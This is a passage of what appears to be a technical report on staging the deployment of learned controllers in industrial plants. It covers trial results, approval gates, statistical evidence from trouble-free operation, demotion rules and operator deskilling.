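### The heating network in Darmstadt

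The clearest negative result comes from the ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where Lademann and colleagues tested a learned controller on a heating network. Two engines burn gas to produce heat and electricity, a boiler produces only heat, and a tank stores heat for later. The controller has to supply hot water as cheaply as possible, at 70 °C during production or 55 °C when only the building needs heat. A good controller would run the engines when electricity is expensive and store any heat that isn't needed yet.

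*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* compares the learned controller with the existing rules over 90 days in simulation and three days on the real network.

| Measure | Rules, simulation | Learned, simulation | Rules, real network | Learned, real network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
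| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean engine runtime (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the learned controller cut costs by 18% and kept the water slightly closer to its target temperature. On the real network, it cost 4% more than the rules and missed the temperature by three times as much. Its emissions were still slightly lower. Engine runtime was the only measure on which it did better relative to the rules than it had in simulation. Longer runtimes are better because each start wears the engine.

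Three days is a short trial, and the two controllers did not start from the same state. The researchers reproduced the heat demand, the factory's electrical load and its operating mode, but they could not set the storage tanks' starting temperature. A tank that starts hot supplies heat that the plant does not have to generate during the trial, and that heat covers a share of total demand about 30 times as large in a three-day trial as in a 90-day one. A difference in starting temperature could easily account for a cost gap of 0.3 ct/kWh.

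The starting state is a less convincing explanation for the temperature difference. Suppose the tank was 20 K too cold when the learned controller's trial began and warmed at a steady rate over six hours. If the reported shortfall is an average over the three days, the cold start would add about 0.8 K to it, a third of the 2.4 K difference between the controllers.

Lademann and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the simulation. They had calibrated it with measurements from the real network, and in a two-day check its electricity and gas totals were within 6% and 5% of the measured ones. But several of the fitted parameters were at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests that the fit was compensating for something the model lacked or for measurement errors. Totals can also hide errors in timing. If the simulated tank warms up and cools down an hour too early, the simulation may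 still give the right gas total over two days while misleading a controller that decides every three minutes whether to charge or discharge the tank.

The controller's strategy was odd in both settings. It kept the storage tank permanently in use, switched often between charging and discharging, and never started the second engine. This steadied the network but did little to exploit changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute the strategy to the lack of forecasts among the controller's inputs, the weights in its reward and the heavy discounting of future rewards. These factors explain the strategy well, but not why the controller lost its advantage over the rules, because it had the same limitations in simulation and still beat them there.

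The existing rules took over whenever the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left a fixed range (45–85 °C during production), and the learned controller resumed control once the temperature was back inside. The results include any such periods, so the finding of stable operation applies to the learned controller and its fallback together. The setup also worked as a tightly limited closed-loop trial should, because the researchers found out within days that a promising controller performed poorly, and the only harm was some lukewarm water.

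### Honeywell's trial at Borouge

In January 2026, the petrochemical company Borouge announced that it had completed a trial of autonomous operations with Honeywell at its Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports that the trial took place in live production and indicated potential for up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs, though these figures are projections rather than measured gains. Neither this announcement nor Honeywell's June announcement (2026) names the production unit, the variables the system could change or the people who had to approve its actions.

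Descriptions of the product, Experion Cognition, suggest that it does a different job from the controllers in Yokkaichi and Utah. It looks for abnormal situations, such as a faulty sensor, and responds in ways the plant's experts have already verified. According to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), it can act in closed loop, for instance by replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. But in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026), Honeywell's Graeme Laycock describes a system that makes changes once the user approves them and that the user can pause. The product apparently allows both arrangements, and Borouge may have tested either.

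When an AI replaces a sensor reading with a calculated value, every loop that uses the reading responds to the new value. If the calculated temperature is 2 degrees too low, a PID loop will heat the process until it is 2 degrees too hot, even though the AI never wrote to a valve or a setpoint. A clamp on setpoints would not prevent this, so a plant that allows such replacements needs a separate limit on how far the calculated value may differ from the sensor's reading, or from a second sensor's.

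### Wastewater plants

Two recent studies of wastewater treatment stop before closed-loop control. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (2026) tested its models on data from real plants only in shadow mode. The paper acknowledges that this supports using the models to screen options and advise operators, but is not evidence of a benefit in closed loop. Its results also show how averages across plants can mislead. One of its main results was a 43.6% reduction in regret, the loss from failing to choose the best available action, but most of that reduction came from a single plant.

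*Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes a learned simulator that lets operators compare possible actions at one plant. The simulator learned from ordinary operating records, so its predictions reflect associations that may not be causal, as with the models fitted to the tank's log. The researchers therefore require operator review and do not use the simulator to design a controller. These limits are sensible until someone has tested the predicted effects by making deliberate changes at the plant.

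### How far to trust the published gains

Most of the favourable evidence comes from companies that sell or use the controllers. Yokogawa and its customer wrote or supplied the accounts of the butadiene column, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of it. The plant has kept the controller for four years, which suggests that it is worth having but is weaker evidence that it saves exactly 40%. Google's alternating-day building trials measured savings better, although the companies involved ran those too.

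Publication bias is a bigger problem for small gains than for large ones. Suppose 100 plants install controllers that save nothing, and each compares energy use before and after. If changes in feed and weather give these comparisons an error with a standard deviation of 5%, about 16 plants will measure a saving of more than 5%. If only those 16 publish, the average published saving will be about 7.6%. Such selection could produce a gain as small as the 2% at Big West without any real improvement. It could hardly produce the 40% saving at Yokkaichi unless the comparison there was much less accurate than in this example.

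None of these accounts describes a plant that closed the loop and later withdrew the controller. Such plants probably exist, given how often plants have abandoned MPC, but vendors and their customers have little reason to publicize a withdrawal. The ETA result became public because researchers were studying the difficulties of deployment. A company that had spent 18 months on a similar project might have gone back to its old rules without reporting it.

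Even a real gain over manual control does not show that a plant needed a learned controller. At Big West, operators ran the debutaniser differently from shift to shift, so any automatic controller that behaved consistently might have improved it. The Yokkaichi column has only two valves to adjust, a small control problem by MPC standards. Split-range control, a standard PID arrangement, might also seem to suit the column, since it can use the cheaper heat source first and add steam only when that source is fully open.

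ENEOS reasonably answers that its staff tried conventional automation and it failed. Yokogawa adds that advanced process control performs poorly under rapid vaporisation and major changes in feed composition. However, the companies have not described how they tuned the earlier controllers or how much effort they put into them. An MPC project with its own simulator, six months of operator review and 18 months of vendor attention might have succeeded where the earlier attempts did not.

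A plant could compare a learned controller with a well-tuned model predictive control (MPC) system by alternating them under similar conditions. Researchers in Darmstadt have run both, along with a controller in which heating equipment bids in a simulated market. *Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) provides the results from the simulation and the real network, so engineers elsewhere can check the comparison.

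## Deciding when a controller may move up or must step down

Plants rarely publish their criteria for giving a learned controller more authority. The 30-day minimum for the first run at Yokkaichi is one of the few public examples. Official guidance covers some of these decisions, but no public standard seems to address them stage by stage. The table is therefore a recommendation, based on what a plant can and cannot learn at each stage.

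| Step up | Question to answer | Evidence available | What it leaves out | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests to shadow mode | Is the controller worth connecting, and is the connection one-way? | Results in simulation and on old records, including upsets | Faults in live data and timing; errors in the simulator | Control engineer and network-security engineer |
| Shadow to advisory mode | Are the proposals worth an operator's time? | Late, missing and forbidden proposals; large disagreements, sorted by condition | The plant's response to any proposal | Control engineer and operations manager |
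| Advisory mode to operator-approved setpoints | Will the software write the right value to the right place? | Reasons for refusals; response to the advice operators followed; a test of the write path | The effect of every move that operators refused | Operations manager and DCS engineer |
| Operator-approved setpoints to closed loop, tight limits | What is the worst the controller can do within its limits, and can the plant take control back? | Worst-case calculation; fallback drills; response to accepted moves | How the controller handles an unbroken run of its own moves | Plant manager, once safety staff and operators agree |
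| Tight to wider limits | Is the extra benefit worth the extra risk? | Takeovers, time spent at the limits, swings, measured savings | Behaviour beyond the old limits; conditions that never occurred | The same people, for each widening |

### Evidence for a step up

Engineers should list the plant's operating conditions and record what the controller did in each. The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, suggest listing seasons, times of day, weather, raw materials, start-up and shutdown, and the early and late stages of a reaction. If the record lacks a condition, the controller may still move up, but it should have no authority in that condition until someone has tested it there.

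Two projects in the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) handled coverage of operating conditions differently. Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR, which then owned the Yokkaichi plant, tested a distillation controller on a year of data from the real equipment, almost certainly the butadiene column. That data covered each season only once. The oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks wanted their system to report when the plant left the range of its training data. They also set a target for how often the system could misclassify conditions outside that range as inside it. A plant that relies on such a warning has to test both the warning and the controller.

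Engineers should explain limit violations as well as count them. Suppose the reactor's controller spends 40% of its time at the upper clamp on the jacket temperature. It may be keeping the jacket warmer because that saves money, or because a faulty sensor is reading low. An engineer should find out which before anyone widens the clamp.

The reasons for refusals and takeovers matter more than their rate. Suppose operators refused 20 recommendations to reduce the steam to a column, 12 of them because of a leaking heat exchanger that no sensor measures. In closed loop, nobody would supply that information, so before promoting the controller, the plant needs a way to detect the leak, a switch operators can use to report it, or a rule that returns control to them while it lasts.

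A fallback counts as evidence only if someone has used it recently, so the first drills should come before the plant closes the loop.

A controller's benefit can be measured only once its actions reach the plant, and whether it appears to help can depend on the baseline. Yokogawa and JSR's stated aim was better energy efficiency than before the AI was introduced. That comparison is simple, but it counts improvements in feed or weather as the controller's benefit, along with any gains that could have come from tuning the old controller properly. A fairer test alternates the new controller with a well-tuned version of the old one. When deciding whether to widen the new controller's limits, the baseline should be its own performance under the tight limits. If it saves 4% with a 2-degree limit and would probably save 4.3% with a 3-degree limit, it may be reasonable to keep the tighter limit.

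### Who signs

The Liaison Council gives a typical division of labour, which companies can adapt. Quality-assurance staff test the system and carry out the acceptance inspection, safety staff review the test results, and operators and their managers review whether the system does its job. Corporate planners then decide whether to put it into use. The quality-assurance staff may need to be independent of the developers. The guidelines also require tests before start-up, even for a reinforcement-learning controller that could keep improving in service.

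How strict the assessment must be depends on the damage a mistake could do and on whether a person stands between the AI and the plant. The guidelines express this strictness as a level from 0 to 1, where a higher level means stricter requirements for the AI's data, testing and maintenance.

| Worst effect of a mistake | AI informs a person's judgment | A person confirms the AI's output | Output goes straight to the plant |
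|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or damage of ¥100 million or more | Full safety assessment | Full safety assessment | Full safety assessment |
| Other injuries needing medical attention, or damage of ¥10 million or more | 0.2 | Full safety assessment | Full safety assessment |
| Very slight injury, or smaller damage | 0.1 | 0.2 | Full safety assessment |
| The same, if people can easily avoid it | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
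| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the three middle rows, removing the person raises the required level or triggers a full assessment of the plant's safety systems. A controller's approval as an adviser is therefore not enough for closed-loop control. Yokogawa and JSR's published example covers only the advisory arrangement, in which operators decided whether to use each value.

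Independent interlocks can move a controller to a lower row by reducing the damage a mistake could do. The guidelines prohibit giving a learned component any safety function above the lowest of the four integrity levels used for safety systems. This division is sensible because engineers know how to show that conventional protection works. Once the company has shown this, it can set less demanding requirements for the neural network.

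### What trouble-free time proves

The butadiene column ran for 840 hours without a takeover. To see how much that proves, suppose takeovers are independent and occur at a constant average rate $\lambda$. The chance of none in $T$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

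After 840 hours without a takeover, the upper bound on the takeover rate is about one per 280 hours, or 31 a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the run is too short to rule out a takeover every 12 days. The plant would need three years without a takeover to lower the bound to one a year. Four such years with an unchanged controller would lower it only to one per 16 months.

A team can also undermine the test by restarting the count after each takeover. Suppose a controller needs a takeover every 30 days on average and must run for 30 days without one to pass. It has a 37% chance of passing at the first attempt. If the trial continues with the count reset after each takeover, the controller will pass after about 52 days on average, without any improvement. Engineers should therefore fix the length of the trial in advance and count every takeover in it. One takeover in 840 hours would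 give a bound of one per 177 hours. This is worse than the bound for no takeovers but not disastrous, and the cause of the takeover would matter more than the change in the bound.

Neither assumption is very realistic. Takeovers tend to come in clusters, because one upset can cause several, and the rate depends on what the plant is doing. If the plant spends $h_i$ hours in condition $i$, where the takeover rate is $\lambda_i$, the expected number is

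$$\sum_i \lambda_i h_i$$

A summer trial includes no frost, so frost adds nothing to the calculated takeover rate, however badly the controller handles frozen instrument lines. Another month of summer would not help. The trial also provides less evidence about each condition that does occur than its total hours suggest. If 840 hours are divided equally among six combinations of feedstock and product grade, each gets 140 hours, and the bound on its takeover rate is about one per 47 hours.

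Calendar time also includes hours in which the controller was off, was held at a limit or had no disturbance to correct, so counting disturbances is often more useful. If a controller handles ten independent feed changes without a takeover, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing at the next similar one is 26%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 feed changes without a takeover. A plant that changes feed once a week would need more than a year, so engineers usually have to combine a few real changes with many simulated ones.

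Demonstrating safety from past operation is much harder for driverless cars. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite a calculation that a car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as the average American driver. They propose a more modest claim about the chance of operating safely for a limited future period. If that period goes well, the operator can justify a longer one or a larger fleet. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes a similar argument for aircraft. About 1,000 test flights cannot establish safety over a type's whole life, but they may support operating a small fleet for six months.

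The method starts from a stated belief and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose engineers give a probability $p$ that the controller would never need a takeover in the present conditions. If it does need them, they assume whatever rate makes the prediction most pessimistic. After $T$ clean hours, the chance of another $h$ is at least

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \frac{p + (1-p)e^{-\lambda(T+h)}}{p + (1-p)e^{-\lambda T}}$$

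With $p = 0.5$ and 840 clean hours, the chance of no takeover is at least 97% over the next 84 hours, 83% over the next 840 and 60% over the next 8,400. This record can therefore justify another few days at the present limits, but it is poor support for a year without review.

The weak point in this reasoning is $p$, because simulation and shadow mode may justify some confidence, but nobody can calculate that it should be 50%. If the confidence is misplaced, people near the first machines are at risk while the operator finds out. On a public road, the first evidence of a fault may be a death. The reasoning is much better suited to a plant with tight limits and working interlocks, where the first evidence is more likely to be a poor batch.

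Evidence also loses value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for automated vehicles, starting from a confidence of 0.80 that the system is reliable enough. Confidence rises to 0.844 after 200 failure-free scenarios in new conditions, and adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it only to about 0.899. The example assumes that the new conditions are probably easier, so a controller going from summer into winter may deserve even less credit for its past record.

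### An approval gate for trained controllers

*DEPLOY-RL* replaces part of the judgment with a calculation, made before a controller leaves offline testing. The method has three steps.

The program begins with stress tests in a simulator, using sensor noise, delays, drift and process disturbances. Limit violations, severe worst cases and slow recovery lower a run's score, and a score below 0.8 counts as a failure. The program fits a statistical model to the scores so far and chooses the next test where the predicted score is close to 0.8, the prediction is uncertain and the conditions are likely to occur in service. Random testing would waste many runs on conditions where the result is obvious. The program's method took 152 runs, compared with 280 and 320 for two other methods.

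The researchers next calculated a conservative bound on the controller's risk. A neural network estimates this risk, $\hat{p}$, from the stress tests. The estimate may be too low, so the researchers also applied the network to 500 other controllers that they had already classified as safe or unsafe (failing in more than 5% of runs) in fresh simulated runs. They used the network's underestimates on these controllers to calculate a margin $q$, large enough to cover about 90% of the cases, and added it to $\hat{p}$.

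The decision then follows a fixed rule:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{deploy} & \text{if } \hat{p} + q \le 0.05 \\ \text{refuse} & \text{if } \hat{p} > 0.05 \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a risk limit of 0.05 and a margin of 0.01, a controller with an estimated risk of 0.02 passes and one with 0.08 fails. At 0.045, the estimate is within the limit but the upper bound of 0.055 is not, so the gate abstains and a conventional controller runs the process. A margin above 0.05 would rule out every approval, because even an estimated risk of zero would give a bound over the limit.

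Of the controllers the gate approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival method. Without the option to abstain, the gate's figure rose to 16.4%. On the same measure, PID control had a figure of 22.3% and a cautious form of MPC 11.2%. These results come from two simulated processes, but they suggest that falling back to conventional control is not automatically safe.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the test results may suggest. It limits to 10% the chance that a controller is both unsafe and approved:

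$$P(\text{approved and unsafe}) \le 0.10$$

Suppose the gate tests 100 controllers and approves ten, all of them unsafe. Unsafe approvals make up 10% of the controllers tested, which is within the bound even though every approval was wrong. The guarantee therefore does not limit the probability that an approved controller is unsafe, which is what a plant manager wants to know.

The guarantee also assumes that the new controller comes from the same population as the 500 used to set the margin. A team breaks this assumption if it trains 50 controllers and submits the one with the best simulated results, as many teams would. Even a "safe" controller may fail in up to 5% of runs. A run in the papermaking simulation lasts eight hours, so this could mean one bad shift in 20 under the assumed mix of normal and stressful conditions.

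The guarantee holds only for a mix of 70% normal and 30% stressful conditions. Wrongful approvals rose to 7.2% when the conditions shifted by 10%, and to 19.4% when they shifted by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%, but plant staff have to notice the shift first. The paper recommends a shadow run as well as the gate.

### Human approval or fixed limits

In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart (ASD's ACSC) and their partners issued voluntary guidance. Companies that follow it should start on test equipment, move to more realistic setups that include real control hardware, and only then continue testing in production. They should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, for instance when performance or safety falls below a required level. The guidance gives no numbers, which is reasonable for a document that covers both dams and chemical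 plants, so each plant has to find its own.

The agencies advise limiting, but not banning, active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety and delays in the AI's response. Their guidance suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring a person in. Practice at the butadiene column and the cooling plants seems to conflict with this advice, but a plant where operators set the limits, receive a warning when the process nears them and can switch the controller off arguably has a human in the loop already.

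Fixed limits are often better protection than having an operator approve every move, because they work equally well at any hour. MPC has also run for decades without anyone approving its individual moves. Operators are better at noticing what the limits don't cover, such as a smell, a leak or maintenance work nearby. This favours having an operator supervise the process, with the ability to intervene, over having one approve each move.

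Learned controllers are becoming available faster than evidence of how they perform in closed loop. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces that AI functions, including AI control, are now standard in its CENTUM control system, so more plants will be able to run these controllers in closed loop without a special project.

The agencies' advice is therefore a good default for a plant that has not yet tested its limits and fallback. As a permanent rule, it would be too strict for a slow process with independent interlocks, where the controller's worst permitted move does little harm. The Japanese table suits both cases better because it requires more evidence when the possible damage is greater. The agencies are stricter about language models, which they say almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants.

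### Sending a controller back

Fallback takes seconds and can be automatic. Demotion is a slower decision about what authority the controller should have when it returns. Published accounts describe many fallback rules but hardly any demotion rules, so the following table is again a recommendation.

| Event | Immediate response | Where the controller goes next |
|---|---|---|
| It acted on wrong or missing data | Fallback | Shadow mode, until it handles the same fault correctly |
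| Its swings grew when engineers widened the limits | Restore the old limits, or fall back if the swings continue | Simulation, then closed loop under tight limits |
| It drove the process past an alarm limit or into a trip | Fallback | Offline tests, until engineers know the cause |
| The plant entered an untested condition | Fallback | Shadow or advisory mode in that condition only |
| The fallback failed a drill | Operators take control | Advisory mode, until the fallback passes |
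| A fair comparison found no benefit | None needed | Retuning or retirement |

A controller that must step down should return to a stage that can reveal its fault. One that caused oscillations could run in shadow mode for a month without showing the problem, because the incumbent controller keeps the process steady. It needs testing in a simulator that reproduces the oscillations, and then in another closed-loop trial where it can do little harm. If the controller instead misread a frozen sensor, testing it in shadow mode can show whether the repair worked.

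Demotion also needs a threshold for takeovers, because a single one may be bad luck or an operator's caution. If the plant can tolerate one takeover per 280 hours, three or more would occur by chance in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. Three in a week is therefore a reasonable trigger for demotion, whereas a trigger of one would demote an acceptable controller in almost half of all weeks. A takeover that prevented a serious upset should trigger a review by itself.

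Engineers should write these thresholds down before the trial, when nobody yet has a reason to dismiss a takeover as a misunderstanding. The Liaison Council similarly says that before a system enters service, companies often need to set the criteria for updating it. If a repair changes the controller, its earlier trouble-free hours count only for the old version, and the new version needs its own approval.

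Promoting a controller to the next stage should require several signatures, but any operator on shift should be able to take it out of service alone. The requirements for returning it to service should be proportionate to the reason it was removed. If every takeover meant repeating six months of advisory mode, operators would soon learn to leave the controller on even when they had doubts about it.

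## What happens to operators' attention and manual skill

Operators get less practice as a learned controller does more of the work. The butadiene column at Yokkaichi still relies on operators to adjust the valves by hand as a fallback, but they missed about 3,360 rounds of adjustment, one every 15 minutes, in the first 35 days of closed-loop control.

### The operator's job at each stage

| Stage | Operator's job | Practice that remains | Practice that disappears |
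|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Makes every move | All of it | None |
| Advisory mode | Judges recommendations and carries them out by hand | Making moves and seeing how the plant responds | Working out the right move unaided |
| Operator-approved setpoints | Accepts or refuses each change | Judging proposals, if she reads them | Timing and entering the moves |
| Closed loop, tight limits | Watches the controller and takes over if it fails | Corrections too large for the controller's limits | Routine small corrections |
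| Closed loop, wider limits | Watches more variables and takes over in larger upsets | Start-ups, shutdowns and rare takeovers | Handling ordinary disturbances |

Operators begin to lose some of their skill in advisory mode, when the controller recommends moves but they still make them. An operator who used to work out that wetter feed needs more steam now reads the recommendation on a screen. She still changes the steam flow and sees what happens, but she no longer practises the reasoning. In closed loop, the controller makes the routine moves too, and she spends long hours watching, with an occasional emergency to handle.

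### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why monitoring automation prepares operators poorly for emergencies. Designers often regard operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. They leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes checking that the automation works and taking over when it doesn't.

Taking over from the controller requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator changes a process from one level to another with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. An operator who has spent years watching a controller may be a beginner again and have to wait to see what each adjustment does. If the process swings, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged the adjustment.

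Operators also tend to have to take over when something is already wrong with the process. They then need more skill and less other work than usual, but are likely to be less skilled and busier. Because operators practise less often as automation improves, Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they gained through years of manual control, and that later operators will lack those skills. This could make an early rollout look safer than it is. The veterans who reviewed the controller's advice at Yokkaichi had run the column by hand for years, but someone who joined the plant after 2022 may never have done so for a whole shift.

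*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on earlier studies, not an experiment, and it groups together several problems that need different remedies. Operators' vigilance can fall within an hour. As advice proves reliable, operators become too ready to accept it. They can lose track of the plant's state in a single shift, while their manual skill fades over months or years.

### Falling vigilance and over-acceptance

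Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Making them write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An operator's presence therefore doesn't amount to continuous monitoring, and a plant needs automatic alarms for rare faults.

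Even an alert operator can accept the software's recommendations too readily. If one in 200 is wrong, she has to check 199 good ones for each bad one she catches. And if the plant installed the software because it weighs more variables than a person can, she may be able to judge only whether a recommendation looks acceptable, not whether it is right.

Having operators check every recommendation does not necessarily improve performance. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer advice made overall performance worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Advice is useful only if operators can tell which recommendations need closer checking.

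People can start relying on an AI before it gives any advice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer in mammograms when they expected help from an AI. It cites another in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when an AI was looking for polyps. Operators could likewise watch a column less carefully if they expect the controller to catch anything unusual.

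### Losing track of the plant

Operators who run a process by hand keep a mental picture of it, including what they expect to happen next and what they plan to do about it. Bainbridge reports that they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a controller doesn't have time to do this.

A good controller can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. Suppose the reactor's cooling surface slowly fouls, and the controller lowers the jacket temperature by 0.1 degrees a day to compensate. The reactor stays at 95 °C for 20 days, until the jacket temperature reaches its clamp 2 degrees below the base value. An operator making those corrections by hand would probably have noticed the trend, but one who watches only the reactor temperature sees nothing wrong until the controller can't lower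 the jacket temperature any further.

Researchers have studied this loss of awareness by comparing different degrees of automation. For example, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* classes an alarm that identifies a specific problem as more automated than a general alarm, and a system that also recommends a response as more automated still.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise their earlier meta-analysis of 18 automation studies. While the automation worked, more of it improved performance and reduced workload. When it failed, people who had used more of it performed worse and tended to be less aware of the situation. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

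In a meta-analysis of experiments, most of which used students, a higher degree of automation went with better performance in routine operation (average rank correlation 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance when people had to resume the task by hand (−0.34). The second correlation was much stronger, at −0.90, in studies where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, but that figure appears to rest on only two studies.

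If the finding holds in plants, it may matter more to operators when the controller starts giving advice than when the loop is closed. An advisory screen could instead show the purity expected at 14, 14.5 and 15 tonnes of steam an hour and let the operator choose. This would take her more time, but she would keep practising the decision.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, found no such trade-off among professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator with different degrees of automation. Their measured awareness rose as automation increased, and their performance in failures did not get worse.

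Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment should have made the automation fail. Instead, a valve in the simulated plant failed to close, while the software that helped the crews with their procedures kept working. The awareness test covered which measurements were important, not their current values. Eight crews in each condition may also have been too few to detect a difference, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved.

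The objection about the valve is convincing, because a crew with working automation and a broken valve is in a much better position than a crew whose automation has just stopped. The experiment is still useful evidence about equipment faults that occur while the automation is working, which may be the more common situation in a plant. A learned controller that keeps working through an upset could leave the operator free to find the cause. Drills should therefore include both plant faults with the controller running and failures of the controller itself.

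### How quickly manual skill fades

An operator can remember every step of a procedure and still carry it out badly. *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019) used a simulated process-control task to study how stress and refresher training affect what people retain. Two related experiments, each with 68 people, compared four ways to refresh a start-up procedure. Practising the procedure again and having to demonstrate it both helped people keep the skill, though demonstrating it took more mental effort. Mental rehearsal and being tested on the steps helped them keep their knowledge of the procedure.

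Long initial training may not protect a skill indefinitely. A review of research on skill retention by MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes an experiment in which 465 students practised keeping a moving marker on target, a task somewhat like correcting a disturbance by hand. Some practised for one hour and others for eight, and the researchers tested them between one day and two years later. Performance fell as the gap grew, and after two years the eight-hour group did no better than the one-hour group. Operators with 20 years' experience have practised far longer than the students, so they probably lose their skill more slowly. A new operator who ran the column by hand for a few days during training is closer to the students.

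Most direct evidence about people who work with AI comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to find polyps during colonoscopies. The system was on some days and off on others. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

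The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose by 74% in the second period, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out other differences. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

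Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than before AI was introduced. Since AI usually raises detection, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had also changed, but it is weak evidence because the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

Lack of practice is also an unlikely cause. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience. If AI did cause the fall, it more likely made them less attentive on the days without it. In that case, alternating between manual and automatic control would not be enough to protect operators, because these doctors were already alternating between working with and without AI.

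In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors over 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
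| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards. But the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and the less experienced doctors gained experience during the trial, which could have masked a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the effect is temporary and disappears once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for an operator who returns to manual control for good, but not for one who has to take over at 03:00 during months of running with a working controller. The Polish doctors' situation is closer to the second case.

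### How automation can help operators

An operator who must keep adjusting one column's valves by hand has less time and attention for problems elsewhere. Bainbridge cites preliminary research linking stress and poor health to fast processes and to frequent actions that operators could not make directly from their controls. Automating a loop that needs constant adjustment may improve the operator's readiness for an upset elsewhere, though she loses practice on that loop.

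The benefit of automatic control depends on how busy the operator is. In experiments that Bainbridge describes, people performed better with manual control when running a single loop, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Pilots reported planning further ahead with an autopilot during emergencies in the aircraft. They planned less when the problem was in the surroundings, presumably because the autopilot was already dealing with it.

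Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that workload in a complex control task was lower at higher levels of automation, during both normal and disrupted operation. Performance also varied least between people at the highest level. That consistency is an advantage for plants where results depend on who is on shift, as at Big West's debutaniser.

AI advice can help in the control room too. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues tested 47 people on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some had a recommendation system that combined reinforcement learning with a model built from expert knowledge. They report that the system reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the situation. They also cite an experiment in which 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors and decided 25% faster when they used software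 to identify the right procedure for faults in a nuclear plant.

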